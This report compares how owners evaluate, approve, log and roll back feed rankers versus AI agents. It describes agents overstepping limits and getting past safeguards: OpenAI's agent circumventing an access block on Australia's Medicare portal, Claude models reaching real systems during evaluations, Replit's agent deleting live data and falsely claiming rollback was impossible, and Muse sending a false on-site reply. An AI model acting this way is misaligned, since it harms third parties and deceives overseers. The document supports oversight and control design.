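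For a feed, both assumptions are rough but sensible. Owners can also check them by running the new version on 1% of users and comparing it with the current one. Even then, a test on existing posts can't predict how publishers will change what they write, as Facebook found after 2018.

### Why an agent's log covers so little

The party planner's log might contain 50,000 e-mails to bakeries, but a new version of the planner would hardly ever write one of them word for word. Strictly speaking, this need not violate common support, because language models typically give every token some probability, however small. The old version could therefore have written almost anything. An owner who can see the token probabilities could calculate importance weights, but the developer of a rented model may not reveal those probabilities.

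The weights would be almost useless, because a few e-mails with huge weights would dominate the estimate. An e-mail's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new version gives each token of a 100-token e-mail a probability 10% higher than the old version did, the e-mail's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If each probability is 10% lower, the weight is about 0.00003.

Off-policy evaluation for rankers also usually assumes that what the system did last time doesn't affect the next situation. This is only roughly true of a feed, since users of X kept following the accounts that its ranker had introduced to them. It is false of an agent, whose actions affect the replies it gets. If the old planner asked a bakery for a large cake and the new one asks for two small ones, the log has no reply to the new request, and every later step starts from a situation that never occurred.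 If the two versions have a 90% chance of taking the same action at each step, they match throughout a 20-step task in only about 12% of cases (0.9²⁰).

The assumptions that make the ranker's method workable don't help much with e-mails. An e-mail's value isn't the sum of its words' values, since a confirmation and a cancellation can differ by one word. The owner could sort e-mails into types, such as "confirms an order" or "asks about price", and the log would probably cover every type. But a confirmation with the wrong price would be the same type as one with the right price, and the owner needs to tell them apart.

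The owner also can't fill the gaps by having the agent act at random. A random e-mail to a bakery may place an order, which is a more serious mistake than showing someone a random post that wastes a moment of their time.

The old method still suits some parts of an agent's work. If an agent must send each support request to one of five teams, the owner can randomise a small share of the choices and estimate how well a new rule would perform, as a feed's owner would. For the rest, the log is mainly useful as a collection of real situations. The owner can give the new version the first 5,000 requests in the log, record the first step it would take for each, and have people or programs judge those steps without carrying them out. The owner learns little from this about later steps, which depend on replies that nobody has written yet.

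### Test environments

To see the agent's later steps, the owner has to supply the replies it would receive. A *test environment* does this by simulating the agent's surroundings, for example with a bakery that exists only as a program, a payment card with no money behind it and invented customers. The agent chooses its own actions there, including ones nobody expected, and the owner checks the result. For the planner, a program can check that one order exists, that the total is under $300, that the cake is gluten-free and that no e-mail went to anyone outside the guest list.

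These checks apply to outcomes, so they work even on actions that nobody could have listed, which is an advantage over reusing logs. The owner still has to write a list of situations.

That list also grows quickly. Suppose the shop varies five things: the budget, the guests' diets, the delivery day, the bakery's reply and how clearly the customer writes. With four versions of each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 situations. With 15 things to vary, there are more than a billion. For the five things, 16 well-chosen tests can include every pair of versions, such as the tightest budget with a gluten-free guest. But any three of the five have 64 combinations, and 16 tests can include at most a quarter of them.

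Test environments miss whatever their builders didn't think to include. The coding agent that emptied Bruno Lemos's users table would have passed a test in a correctly configured project, because the fault lay in the project's settings. A simulated bakery replies in the ways its programmers imagined, while a real one may send a photo, change the price or put instructions in its reply. The checks can be incomplete too. If the shop doesn't check whether the planner lied to the bakery to get a discount, a planner that lies will pass.

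A passed test also applies only to the version the owner tested. The owner may reword the agent's instructions, connect another tool or move to a newer model, and each change can alter what the agent does in a situation it used to handle well. Changing a ranker's weights can also alter its results, but the owner can rerun the whole log overnight. Retesting an agent means carrying out every task again, several times each, because the same agent may act differently from one run to the next.

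Testing a ranking system on old clicks affects nobody, but testing an agent can cause the harm that the test is supposed to detect. A test environment has to resemble the real world to be informative, and the easiest way to achieve that is to connect it to the real world. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and a review in September found a fourth incident from January, as Mint reports. Anthropic said in August that it was writing explicit boundaries into its evaluation environments, checking that they were sealed and adding monitoring that can intervene while a test runs.

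### Asking a person first

An agent's owner can require a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Owners of ranking systems never had this control, because a feed fills a screen in a fraction of a second and nobody could approve each slate of items for hundreds of millions of people. An agent that sends a dozen e-mails an hour can wait for approval.

Approval addresses the main difficulty with composed actions, because someone can read an e-mail the agent has written before it is sent. That person can also notice faults that no rule covers.

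Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in the United States in September 2026, relies heavily on approvals. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), before Muse sends an e-mail or buys something, it shows the user what it is about to do and waits. Purchases need approval every time. For other tasks, the user can let Muse act without asking again and choose how long that permission lasts. The user can also watch Muse browse the web and take over. Meta, as the owner, decides which actions need approval, but the user gives the approval.

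Review takes employees' time and attention. If a shop's planners write 2,000 e-mails a day and an employee needs 30 seconds to read each one, checking them takes almost 17 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Thirty seconds may also be too short, because the employee has to know what the customer agreed to. An employee who approves everything after a glance spends less time but catches few mistakes.

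So agents come with settings that reduce how often they ask the user for approval. Starry Hope's set-up guide *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026) describes two such settings in Muse, one for opening websites and one for using the user's other apps. Both default to the less strict choice. For connected apps, this is "Ask for some actions", which makes Muse ask before actions that may share the user's information or make important changes. A user who wants to be asked every time has to switch the setting to "Always ask".

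Meta also uses a separate program to check Muse's actions against the permissions the user has granted. The program can catch an action that goes beyond those permissions, but it can't detect whether the user understood what the permissions allowed.

### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb's attempt to sell a keyboard through Muse shows how much one permission can cover. He let the agent handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reports that he listed the keyboard at 15 Canadian dollars, and Lautier's *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur* reports that Muse accepted 10. The $600 offer in Mint's account seems to be a mistake, perhaps related to a price display error that Mint also mentions.

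Muse gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged an evening pickup. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised to the buyer from Robb's account before telling Robb what had happened.

Robb said at first that he had approved none of this. David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, responded that in similar reports, Muse had consistently turned out to be following direct instructions and to have asked for permission correctly (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). Robb disputed this.

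The two sides then went through the records together. When Muse first asked to message interested buyers, Robb could allow this once or permanently, and he chose "Allow Always", according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. From then on, Muse could send messages based on a template containing the pickup address that Robb had entered. He had still expected to be asked about each offer.

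Robb approved "send messages to buyers", which has no fixed list of possible actions. A message can accept a price, give out an address or claim that he is at home. Meta's statement that each yes covers only what the user approved was true here, but it didn't protect Robb because his approval was so broad. The agent would have asked him before every purchase, but it arranged a sale without asking, even though the sale also committed him to a price and brought a stranger to his door.

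Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* calls this a gap between permission for a task and approval of an action. Muse could close part of the gap with a narrower prompt that asks for approval whenever a message contains the user's address or accepts less than the listed price. An ordinary program can detect an address, but detecting acceptance is harder, since "sure, see you at eight" accepts an offer without mentioning it.

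A single sale can't show how often people choose "Always", or how often they regret it. Choosing "Always" was reasonable for someone who wanted to stop answering messages about a cheap keyboard. Approving each message would have defeated the purpose of the agent, and most of Robb's replies that day presumably needed no approval.

Refusing permission may not always work either. According to Lautier, the columnist Jason Aten found that Muse's Mac app had copied more than 187,000 lines of his iMessage database after he denied it access to his messages. If that is right, the fault lay in the software around the agent, and no approval prompt could have prevented the copying.

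### What the log shows afterwards

An owner who can't predict every action can still record each one. A useful log of an agent's work contains every tool call with its exact input, the reply, the time, and the permission that allowed the call. Meta says Muse keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do next, along with every permission the user has approved.

Robb's case supports keeping all of this. His screenshots showed the messages, but Mint pointed out that only a log or an explanation from Meta could show why Muse had released the address or treated the pickup as approved. The record of permissions settled the question. Without it, there would have been only Robb's word against Singleton's general claim about earlier reports.

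A log records what an agent did more reliably than why it did it. Muse told Robb that the "Yep I'm here!" reply was its mistake, but a language model writes such explanations after the event, the same way it writes any other text. The template and the "Allow Always" setting are better evidence because ordinary software recorded them.

Feed logs are much easier to search than agent logs. Every row records the same four fields (user, item, position and response), so one query can count how many people saw a particular post. An agent's log mixes searches, payments, scripts and e-mails. A query can count the e-mails and find those that contain a street address, but someone has to read them to learn which ones misled the recipient. A second language model can do the reading, but the owner then has to test that model too.

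Owners can also use logs to improve their tests. After the keyboard sale, Meta could add a test in which a buyer offers less than the asking price while the seller is out. The test would have to check for more than unauthorised messages, because Robb had authorised every message in that sale.

People outside the owner's systems do not see this record. The buyer could not reliably tell which messages came from Robb and which from software, and Robb suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". That label would have helped the buyer more than any log, because he could have asked Robb himself to confirm before setting out.

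Privacy limits what an owner can review. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announces a version for later in the year that encrypts the agent's whole computer, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it." Meta would lose its direct view of what its agent does, whereas feed owners have always been able to read their own logs. In a dispute like Robb's, Meta's staff could presumably examine the record only if the user chose to open it.

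## Can an owner still undo what the system has done?

Engineers use *rollback* to mean either restoring an earlier version of a system or reversing what the faulty version did while it was running. Restoring the earlier version is usually enough for a feed's owner, but an agent's owner often has to reverse the faulty version's effects as well.

### Restoring the earlier version

A ranker's behaviour depends on its code, trained models and weights, and the owner can keep old copies of all three. If a new version fills feeds with clickbait, engineers can send requests back to the previous version, and the next user gets a slate from the old ranker. When Facebook returned its weight on news quality to the usual level after the 2020 election, nobody had to correct the slates shown in November, because users had already scrolled past them.

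Some effects remain after the owner rolls back a faulty version. A rollback can't undo the diet videos a teenager watched on Tuesday evening. Publishers may have changed what they make, as BuzzFeed did after 2018, and users may keep following accounts the ranker introduced to them, as they did on X. The faulty version also leaves records in the owner's data. Instagram can retrain its Explore models every hour on users' reactions, so an owner in Instagram's position would also have to remove Tuesday's records after a rollback, or the restored ranker would learn from reactions to clickbait.

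Restoring the old version is nearly enough when a fault has lasted only a day, because the effects that remain afterward are usually small. Those effects may be most of the harm when a fault lasts for years, as Facebook's weighting of anger did.

For an agent, the same repair leaves much more of the damage in place. Suppose a new version of the party planner orders every cake twice. The shop notices at noon and restores last week's version, which orders correctly from then on. But the bakeries still have the morning's extra orders, the shop has already paid for them, and the parents have e-mails about two deliveries. Switching the planner off would not have undone any of this either.

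An agent may start other agents and hand them parts of its task. Reid and colleagues warn that these can keep running, unseen, after the owner shuts down the agent that started them. They recommend that a shutdown signal pass down the whole chain, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal doesn't arrive.

Reid and colleagues also recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks, so that the owner can return the agents to their last good state. This restores the agents' record of their work but does not undo the work itself. If the checkpoint dates from before the planner ordered the cake, the restored planner has no record of the order and may place it again. Engineers prevent this by giving each order a unique number, so that the bakery's system ignores a second request with the same number. The bakery's software has to support this, and a bakery that takes orders by e-mail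 probably does not have such software.

### Four degrees of reversibility

An agent's actions differ widely in how hard they are to undo.

| Type of action | Example from the party planner | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Looking up cake prices | Usually no undoing is needed |
| Draft change | Writing an e-mail without sending it | Deleting the draft |
| Change that the owner can compensate | Ordering a cake from a bakery that accepts cancellations | A second action that offsets the order, often at a cost |
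| Irreversible change | E-mailing the guests' home addresses to a stranger | Impossible, because the stranger has read them |

Compensating for an action is weaker than undoing it. When the shop cancels a cake order, it gets its money back, perhaps minus a fee, but the baker may already have bought the rice flour and turned away another customer.

The type of an action can change with time. An order that the bakery lets customers cancel until Thursday noon becomes irreversible after that. The type also depends on the surroundings, since a shop can restore a deleted customer record only if it has a copy. Reading can belong at the bottom of the table instead of the top, because an agent can't unread a confidential file, and whatever it copies into its log or memory stays there until somebody removes it.

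An owner therefore can't always sort actions by tool name. `search_cakes` only reads, but a code runner might do any of the four, so a cautious owner treats its actions as irreversible unless it runs in a sandbox.

### Making more actions reversible

The work of coding agents is the easiest to undo, because programmers long ago built *version control* software, which stores every saved state of a set of files and records who changed what. If an agent breaks a program on Wednesday, one command brings back Tuesday's files. But version control covers only files, so it can't recall an e-mail that the broken program sent, and it normally doesn't hold the contents of a live database.

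A good database backup combines a full copy made at regular times with a log of every change since. Suppose the shop copies its database at midnight and an agent empties the customer table at 3 pm. Engineers can load the midnight copy and replay the day's changes up to 2:59 pm. If nobody notices until 5 pm, however, restoring the 2:59 pm version would also erase two hours of new orders, which someone would have to merge back in. The backup must also be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that can delete both the database and its copies could leave engineers with nothing to restore.

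An owner can also *stage* changes by having the agent work on a copy, or put its messages in an outbox, until a person or program releases the result. Drafts are easy to discard before release, but staging gives no protection afterwards. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need to be able to discard staged actions, withdraw the agent's tools or switch to manual work. Otherwise they can approve an action but can't intervene when something goes wrong.

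Staging every action would bring back the problem of a person reading 2,000 e-mails a day. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and keeping human review for those that are high-impact or irreversible. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber makes a similar recommendation in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (2026). He would require a person's approval for deletions, payments, changes to access and messages to outsiders. A program can recognise each of these actions, so the rule is easy to enforce. But a person would then have to approve most of the actions that make a party-planning agent useful.

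Delays work differently, since they need nobody's attention unless something goes wrong. The shop's payment system could hold each payment for 24 hours before sending it, and staff could cancel it in that time. How much this helps depends on how quickly they notice a fault. If a faulty agent makes *r* payments an hour, the hold lasts *D* hours and the owner notices after *T* hours, the number of payments beyond recall is

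r × (T − D) if T is greater than D, and zero otherwise.

If the agent makes six payments an hour, each held for 24 hours, and staff notice a fault after 30 hours, the agent has made 180 payments. The 36 from the first six hours have gone out, but staff can still cancel the other 144. If they had noticed after 20 hours, they could have cancelled every payment made by then. The hold also means that no bakery gets its money on the day of the order, so the planner can't buy a cake for tomorrow from a bakery that wants payment first.

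The last technique, the *compensating transaction*, is an action prepared in advance to offset one that has already taken effect, such as `cancel_cake` for `order_cake`. Suppose the planner books a hall and orders a cake, then finds that no entertainer is free, and the customer gives up on the party. A program undoes the steps in reverse order, cancelling the cake and then the hall. Engineers who design such sequences put the step that is hardest to reverse last. The planner should send the invitations last, because an apology e-mail doesn't remove them from the guests' inboxes.

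Someone has to write each compensating action beforehand, which is feasible for a short list of tools with predictable effects but impossible for a program the agent hasn't written yet. Compensation also requires the cooperation of the other party, such as a bakery, which can refuse.

### A deleted database

Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live data during a code freeze. Reid and colleagues cite the account that the customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, posted on X in July 2025. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and would start separating development databases from live ones.

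The data was recovered because ordinary backup software had stored it where the agent's commands didn't destroy it. A customer who believed the agent's own statement would have given up on recovering it. Cragg's advice to check an agent's work against logs and never against its summary also applies to the agent's account of the damage.

One successful restoration does not show that restorations usually succeed. Reid and colleagues note that public incident collections mainly contain dramatic failures, and that concern for their reputation keeps companies from reporting the rest. They give one other example, in which Meta's alignment director watched an agent delete her e-mails. Nobody has published figures on how many firms got their data back after such a deletion.

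Restoring lost data is also simpler than removing false data. Reid and colleagues describe a mistake in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a chat, files and lasting memories. One agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent couldn't find the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days looking for it while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

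Deleting the empty file would not have been enough, because the agents had also stored the belief in their memories. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. An owner could then at least trace what an invented file had influenced. A feed has a similar problem with its training data, but its owner can delete a day's records with one query.

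### Where the owner's reach ends

The examples so far mix things the shop controls with things it doesn't. Reid and colleagues, in a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, separate them according to the rules that bind the interacting agents. They distinguish three *tiers*, and an owner's power to undo actions shrinks from each tier to the next.

In *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent. If the shop's planner sends a wrong figure to the shop's accounts agent, the shop can stop both agents, correct the ledger and restore the files without asking anyone. Most of the engineering techniques above work best under this arrangement. The exception is information that has already left the shop, so an agent's mistakes are much easier to undo if it handles only internal records than if it can send email outside.

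*Federated governance* covers several organisations that have agreed on common rules, such as sellers on an online marketplace. Reid and colleagues identify a risk in this setting that they call *cross-boundary irreversibility*. Once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation or passed data to it, the agent's owner can't reverse this alone. The owner has to rely on the other organisation's cooperation, a contract's dispute procedure or the law, all of which work at human speed and are therefore much slower than the agents.

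In an invented example, a company's agent negotiates for server hardware. The company mistakenly authorises $20,000 instead of $10,000 and corrects the limit during the talks. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. By then the seller may have set stock aside or hired subcontractors. The buyer can no longer fix its mistake by editing its own records, and in practice has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

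Shared rules can restore some of the control the buyer has lost. The marketplace can require both agents to confirm the terms in a fixed format before a deal counts, and it can add a *clearance period*, during which either side may withdraw. It can also define words such as "delivery" and name an arbitrator. A clearance period works like the shop's 24-hour payment hold, except that it also binds the seller. But if the buyer's agent has sent the seller a customer file, withdrawing the order doesn't let the buyer control what the seller's agent does with the copy.

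*Open environments*, such as the public internet, have no common authority, and an agent may not know who it is dealing with. If a seller keeps the money, there may be no dispute process. Reid and colleagues advise owners to assume that any unknown party could be hostile. An owner can then restrict the agent's permitted actions until few could cause serious harm, or let it deal only with parties that have voluntarily adopted shared standards for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues consider the infrastructure for such standards largely immature, although payments are somewhat further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks see that an agent made a purchase, which should at least help them establish afterwards what happened.

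Limiting an agent's permissions is a sensible response to these problems, since preventing an irreversible action is easier than trying to compensate for it. The tiers hardly matter for a ranker. Its slates appear in the owner's own app, so it stays under singular governance regardless of the owner's relations with other companies.

### The Medicare portal

An owner can undo an action only after someone has noticed it. OpenAI's internal agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives the date as 18 June 2026, which was already early on 19 June in eastern Australia. After being refused access to some of the information, the agent found a way around the block.

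E-mails and text messages that the government later released to parliament show what happened next. The dates below, except that of the announcement, are Australian and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
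| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff find the e-mail in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the access and another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It found the access during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of that breach until a week after it happened.

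The records must have existed all along for the review to find anything. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this." He sells security software, but the dates support his claim. The Australian government also missed the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

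As far as anyone has established, there was little to reverse, so the case is better evidence about delay than about damage. OpenAI said in its e-mail that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted data. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

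Even so, OpenAI could undo almost none of it alone. Deleting the test file would have meant entering the portal a second time without permission. OpenAI could delete its own copies of what the agent had read, but the government would have to take its word for that. Only Services Australia could repair the flaw, which let anyone send commands to the server through the public page without a password. The agency had begun repairs by 14 September, the first working day after it found the e-mail. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, the agency could have started about a month sooner, leaving other intruders less time to find the flaw.

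The warning went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it lay unread for almost 36 hours. Organisations under federated governance can agree beforehand whom to call and how quickly, as Reid and colleagues recommend, but OpenAI had no such agreement with the agency whose portal its agent ended up in.

The remedies so far mostly concern future incidents. The government minister responsible asked staff to move the portal's data from its ageing system to a better-protected one. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response. Albanese later accepted a review's recommendation to make AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Until such a law passes, companies decide whether to notify,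 as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament. A reporting duty could shorten the 29 days that OpenAI took to write, but it would do little about the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet looked and so had nothing to report.

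## Which systems fall between a ranker and an agent?

Systems fall between a ranker and an agent when they keep only some of the properties that make a feed's actions easy to control. The owner of a feed can list its possible actions, score them on one scale, check each one before the system chooses, and expect the direct effects to stay inside the app. A system can lose any one of these properties and keep the rest.

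### Recommenders that write item codes

Some newer recommenders work much like language models. They give each item in a catalogue a code of a few tokens, called a *semantic ID*, and similar items tend to share their first tokens. The model generates a code one token at a time, and the shop shows the item with that code.

A system that writes its output can still be limited to a fixed set of actions. Suppose a model recommends a product by writing a three-token code, and each token has 1,000 possible values. The model could write a billion codes, but a shop with 10 million products uses only 1% of them. *xGR* (2025) describes software for running such models at scale, which excludes the other codes by *masking*. Before the model picks each token, the software lowers the scores of all tokens that lead to no real product, until the model has almost no chance of choosing them.

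*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) applies the same restriction with a tree of all valid codes, in which the model can only follow existing branches. To ban a product, the owner deletes its branch. The model also writes out its reasoning before it picks items. That text can take any form, but the result is still an ordered list of catalogue items, and the owner can check those items in advance.

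The restriction adds computing time. *Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2025) reports that searching without it took significantly less. An owner who drops the restriction has to look up each code afterwards and discard any that match nothing.

These recommenders can also miss good items without anyone noticing. They usually rely on *beam search*, which keeps only the few most promising beginnings of codes at each step. Suppose it keeps two, and the model gives these probabilities:

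| First token | Probability | Items that share it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Four items at 10% each |
| 2 | 35% | One at 30%, one at 5% |
| 3 | 25% | One at 25% |

Beam search keeps tokens 1 and 2, so it loses the second-best item, at 25%. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026) points out that no later step can bring back an item after the search has dropped its beginning. *Speculative Decoding for Semantic-ID-Based Generative Recommendations* (2026) notes that nothing in the computation reveals that the list is wrong, and proposes a method that certifies when a list is exact. Ordinary feeds have a similar weakness, since their first stage also discards posts that later stages might have ranked highly. Generative recommenders keep all four properties, so an owner can treat them as rankers.

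### Feeds of AI-made video

A feed of videos that people made with an AI tool and then posted is still an ordinary ranker. Each video exists before the ranker selects it, so the owner can check it like any other post.

A feed that generated a video for each viewer as she scrolled would lose two of the properties, because the owner could not list the videos in advance and could check each one only after making it and before showing it. The other two would remain, because every action would still have the form "show this video to this person", and its direct effect would still be a video playing in the app.

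Losing the fixed list of videos would also make user reports less useful. Suppose one viewer in 1,000 reports a certain kind of harmful video, and the platform removes a video after five reports. An ordinary post would be removed after about 5,000 views, even if the ranker would have shown it to a million people. If a million viewers each get their own version, the platform receives about 1,000 reports, each about a video that nobody else will see. Removing those videos wouldn't protect other viewers, so the owner has to find what the reported videos have in common and change the generator.

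The owner could avoid this by generating 10,000 videos overnight, checking them and letting a ranker choose among them the next day. That would restore the fixed action set, but the videos would no longer respond to what a viewer did a minute ago.

### Advertisements that the system writes

On social media, advertisers traditionally wrote the ad and chose its audience, and the platform's system decided who in that audience saw it. Meta is moving the first two tasks to its own software. According to Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg wants advertisers to enter only a credit card number and a business goal. Meta has reportedly said this could be possible by the end of 2026.

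In June 2026, Meta introduced what it called an "end-to-end" tool, at first for selected advertisers, that generates new ads in a brand's style from its earlier ads (Social Media Today, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). Advertisers would need to supply only context and guidance (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). In October, Meta was still testing better conversational guidance for its AI tools (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*). MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a studio where marketers make versions of a video by changing its sound, length, captions or final scene. Marketers who spoke to Marketing Brew in April thought full automation was probably much further off than the end of the year. The October tools fit their view, since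 a marketer still operates them.

How much control the advertiser loses to the studio depends on what the studio generates. With four soundtracks, three lengths, five captions and four final scenes, one video has 240 versions. At 20 seconds each, the advertiser could watch them all in 80 minutes and would notice problems such as a caption that contradicts the final scene. If a model writes new headlines during the campaign, the advertiser can't see them all before the campaign starts. A program or a person can still check each headline before viewers see it, because a campaign usually lasts for days.

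Any advertising system, even one that only ranks, has effects outside the app because it spends the advertiser's money. A system that also writes the advertisements can make promises in the advertiser's name. If a bakery writes ten truthful headlines and the system picks the one that sells the most cakes, the system can't advertise a discount that doesn't exist, whatever its objective. A system that writes its own headlines to raise sales could advertise a false discount, and "half price today" would probably score well.

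Meta, not the advertiser who pays for such mistakes, owns the system and decides how it works. Marketers complain that they have less and less say. Aaron Edwards, who runs the agency The Charles Group, told Marketing Brew that Meta gives advertisers "less control and levers to restrict our targeting". Meta often turned new AI features on by default, and could turn them on again for an advertiser's next campaign after the advertiser had refused them. Meta says that since March 2026 it has saved the choice of advertisers who opt out of its AI tools for generating and altering ads.

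### An assistant with a refund cap

Some agents are close to rankers. For example, a customer service assistant might have four *typed* tools, which accept only inputs of a stated kind. It can look up one of the customer's orders, refund up to $50 on an order, pass the case to one of five teams, or send one of 20 prepared replies. A customer with three orders could receive 15,000 different refunds, counting every amount from one cent to $50 on each order. Adding the three lookups, five teams and 20 replies gives 15,028 possible actions.

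A single comparison with the cap covers every refund, so the owner doesn't have to inspect them one by one. If the tool allows one refund per order, the assistant can give this customer at most $150, however badly the model reasons. The owner of a feed can similarly limit the worst case by removing the worst posts.

Still, the assistant lacks two of a feed's properties. It has no common scale for comparing a $20 refund with passing the case to a person, and a refund takes money out of the shop's account. The cap also doesn't establish whether the customer deserves the money.

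If the shop lets the assistant write its own replies, the assistant no longer chooses from a fixed list of actions. It could tell a customer that $400 will arrive on Friday. The refund cap would block the payment but not the promise, and the shop would have to pay or explain why it won't. An owner who wants to keep such an assistant close to a ranker should therefore give its replies as much attention as the refund tool.

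### Ranking the agent's next steps

*Recommender Systems Should Now Be Designed Towards Agents* (2026) proposes placing a ranker inside the agent's loop. Before each step, a program lists and ranks the currently possible actions, and the agent examines only the first few. The paper is a position paper without experiments and has not been peer reviewed.

Its main example is an agent that has to order a replacement laptop charger from a company's catalogue. The agent has seven options, which the paper would rank as follows:

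1. Check that the charger fits the laptop.
2. Compare it with a similar one.
3. Inspect the best approved charger.
4. Ask for approval of faster shipping.
5. Ask whether a substitute would do.
6. Submit the order immediately.
7. Buy a charger that the company hasn't approved.

An agent with time to consider only two options will check or compare, and will never reach the option to order hastily. The company that runs the catalogue may also have information that the agent lacks. In the example, the compatibility check comes first because buyers have returned 40% of these chargers over a recent defect that the product page doesn't mention.

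The ranking formula adds points for completing the task, matching the request and following the rules, and subtracts points for cost, delay and violations. It ranks asking a person or checking a fact against actions that finish the job, so the result depends on the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that completing the order adds 10 points, a day's delay subtracts 2 and a wrong order subtracts 5. Submitting immediately has a 30% chance of being wrong, so it scores 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. Checking first takes a day and removes the risk, so it scores 10 − 2 = 8 and ranks lower. If a wrong order subtracts 10 instead, submitting immediately scores 7 and checking first ranks higher.

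Facebook's demotions failed for a similar reason when high scores outweighed the penalty. A rule that blocks every order until the agent has checked the charger doesn't depend on any weights. The owner could combine the two by ranking only the actions that the rules allow. The paper instead hypothesizes that ranking checks alongside other actions will work better than adding guardrails afterwards. It proposes testing this by comparing completed tasks, rule violations and how much people have to clean up.

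The proposal gives the owner something like a fixed action set, but only where a program can list the actions, as it can for a catalogue with a few buttons but not for the text of an e-mail to a supplier. The list restricts the agent only if the harness refuses every action that isn't on it.

### A scale of autonomy

Lin and colleagues place recommender systems on a scale from L0 to L6.

| Level | What the system does |
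|---|---|
| L0 | Ranks items from a fixed catalogue |
| L1 | Recommends in a short conversation |
| L2 | Looks up relevant information before it answers |
| L3 | Chooses among tools and calls them in short chains |
| L4 | Plans, acts and checks its own work over many steps, as a single agent |
| L5 | Divides the work among several specialised agents |
| L6 | Forms a "society" of agents, which so far exists only as a concept |

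Research on the upper levels is growing quickly. The survey counted between 27 and 30 papers on agentic recommenders in 2024 and between 90 and 93 in 2025. L4 systems consistently made up over 40% of the papers. The share of L5 systems rose from 22.2% in 2024 to 28.6% in 2026, though the 2026 figure only covers papers up to March. The survey counted research papers and left out ordinary rankers, so its figures don't measure how many companies have replaced theirs.

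An owner can't use a system's level to determine which controls it needs, because the scale measures planning, memory, conversation and adaptation rather than the four properties. For example, an L3 system with a payment tool can spend money, while an L4 system that plans for an hour and then shows a list of products changes nothing outside the app.

Maragheh and Deldjoo distinguish a system's control from its structure. They count a system as fully autonomous in control only if it chooses its own next step. A party-planning system with a fixed order of steps could still have an agent's parts, including tools, memory and division of labour. They call such a system agentic in structure and non-autonomous in control, and treat "agentic" as a matter of degree.

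To isolate the effect of the structure, a pilot study with Amazon product data compared a single call to a language model with pipelines of several agents that followed fixed steps. Each system ranked the products a shopper might choose next. On representative samples, no pipeline ranked better without costing more. Dividing the work among agents helped mainly for shoppers with very varied histories. An owner may therefore gain little from adding agent components to a stable ranking task.

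A fixed order of steps makes testing easier, because the owner can test each step separately. But the owner still can't list every possible action in advance if, for example, the last step is to write an e-mail to a bakery.

### When people act on what they see

One could object that counting only the system's own actions, as this section has so far, understates what a ranker can do, because people act on what they see. A feed can only show posts, but its users may vote, buy, quarrel or lose sleep as a result, and nobody can list those effects in advance. On this view, the party planner and the feed both have open-ended effects, though the feed's effects happen through people instead of tools.

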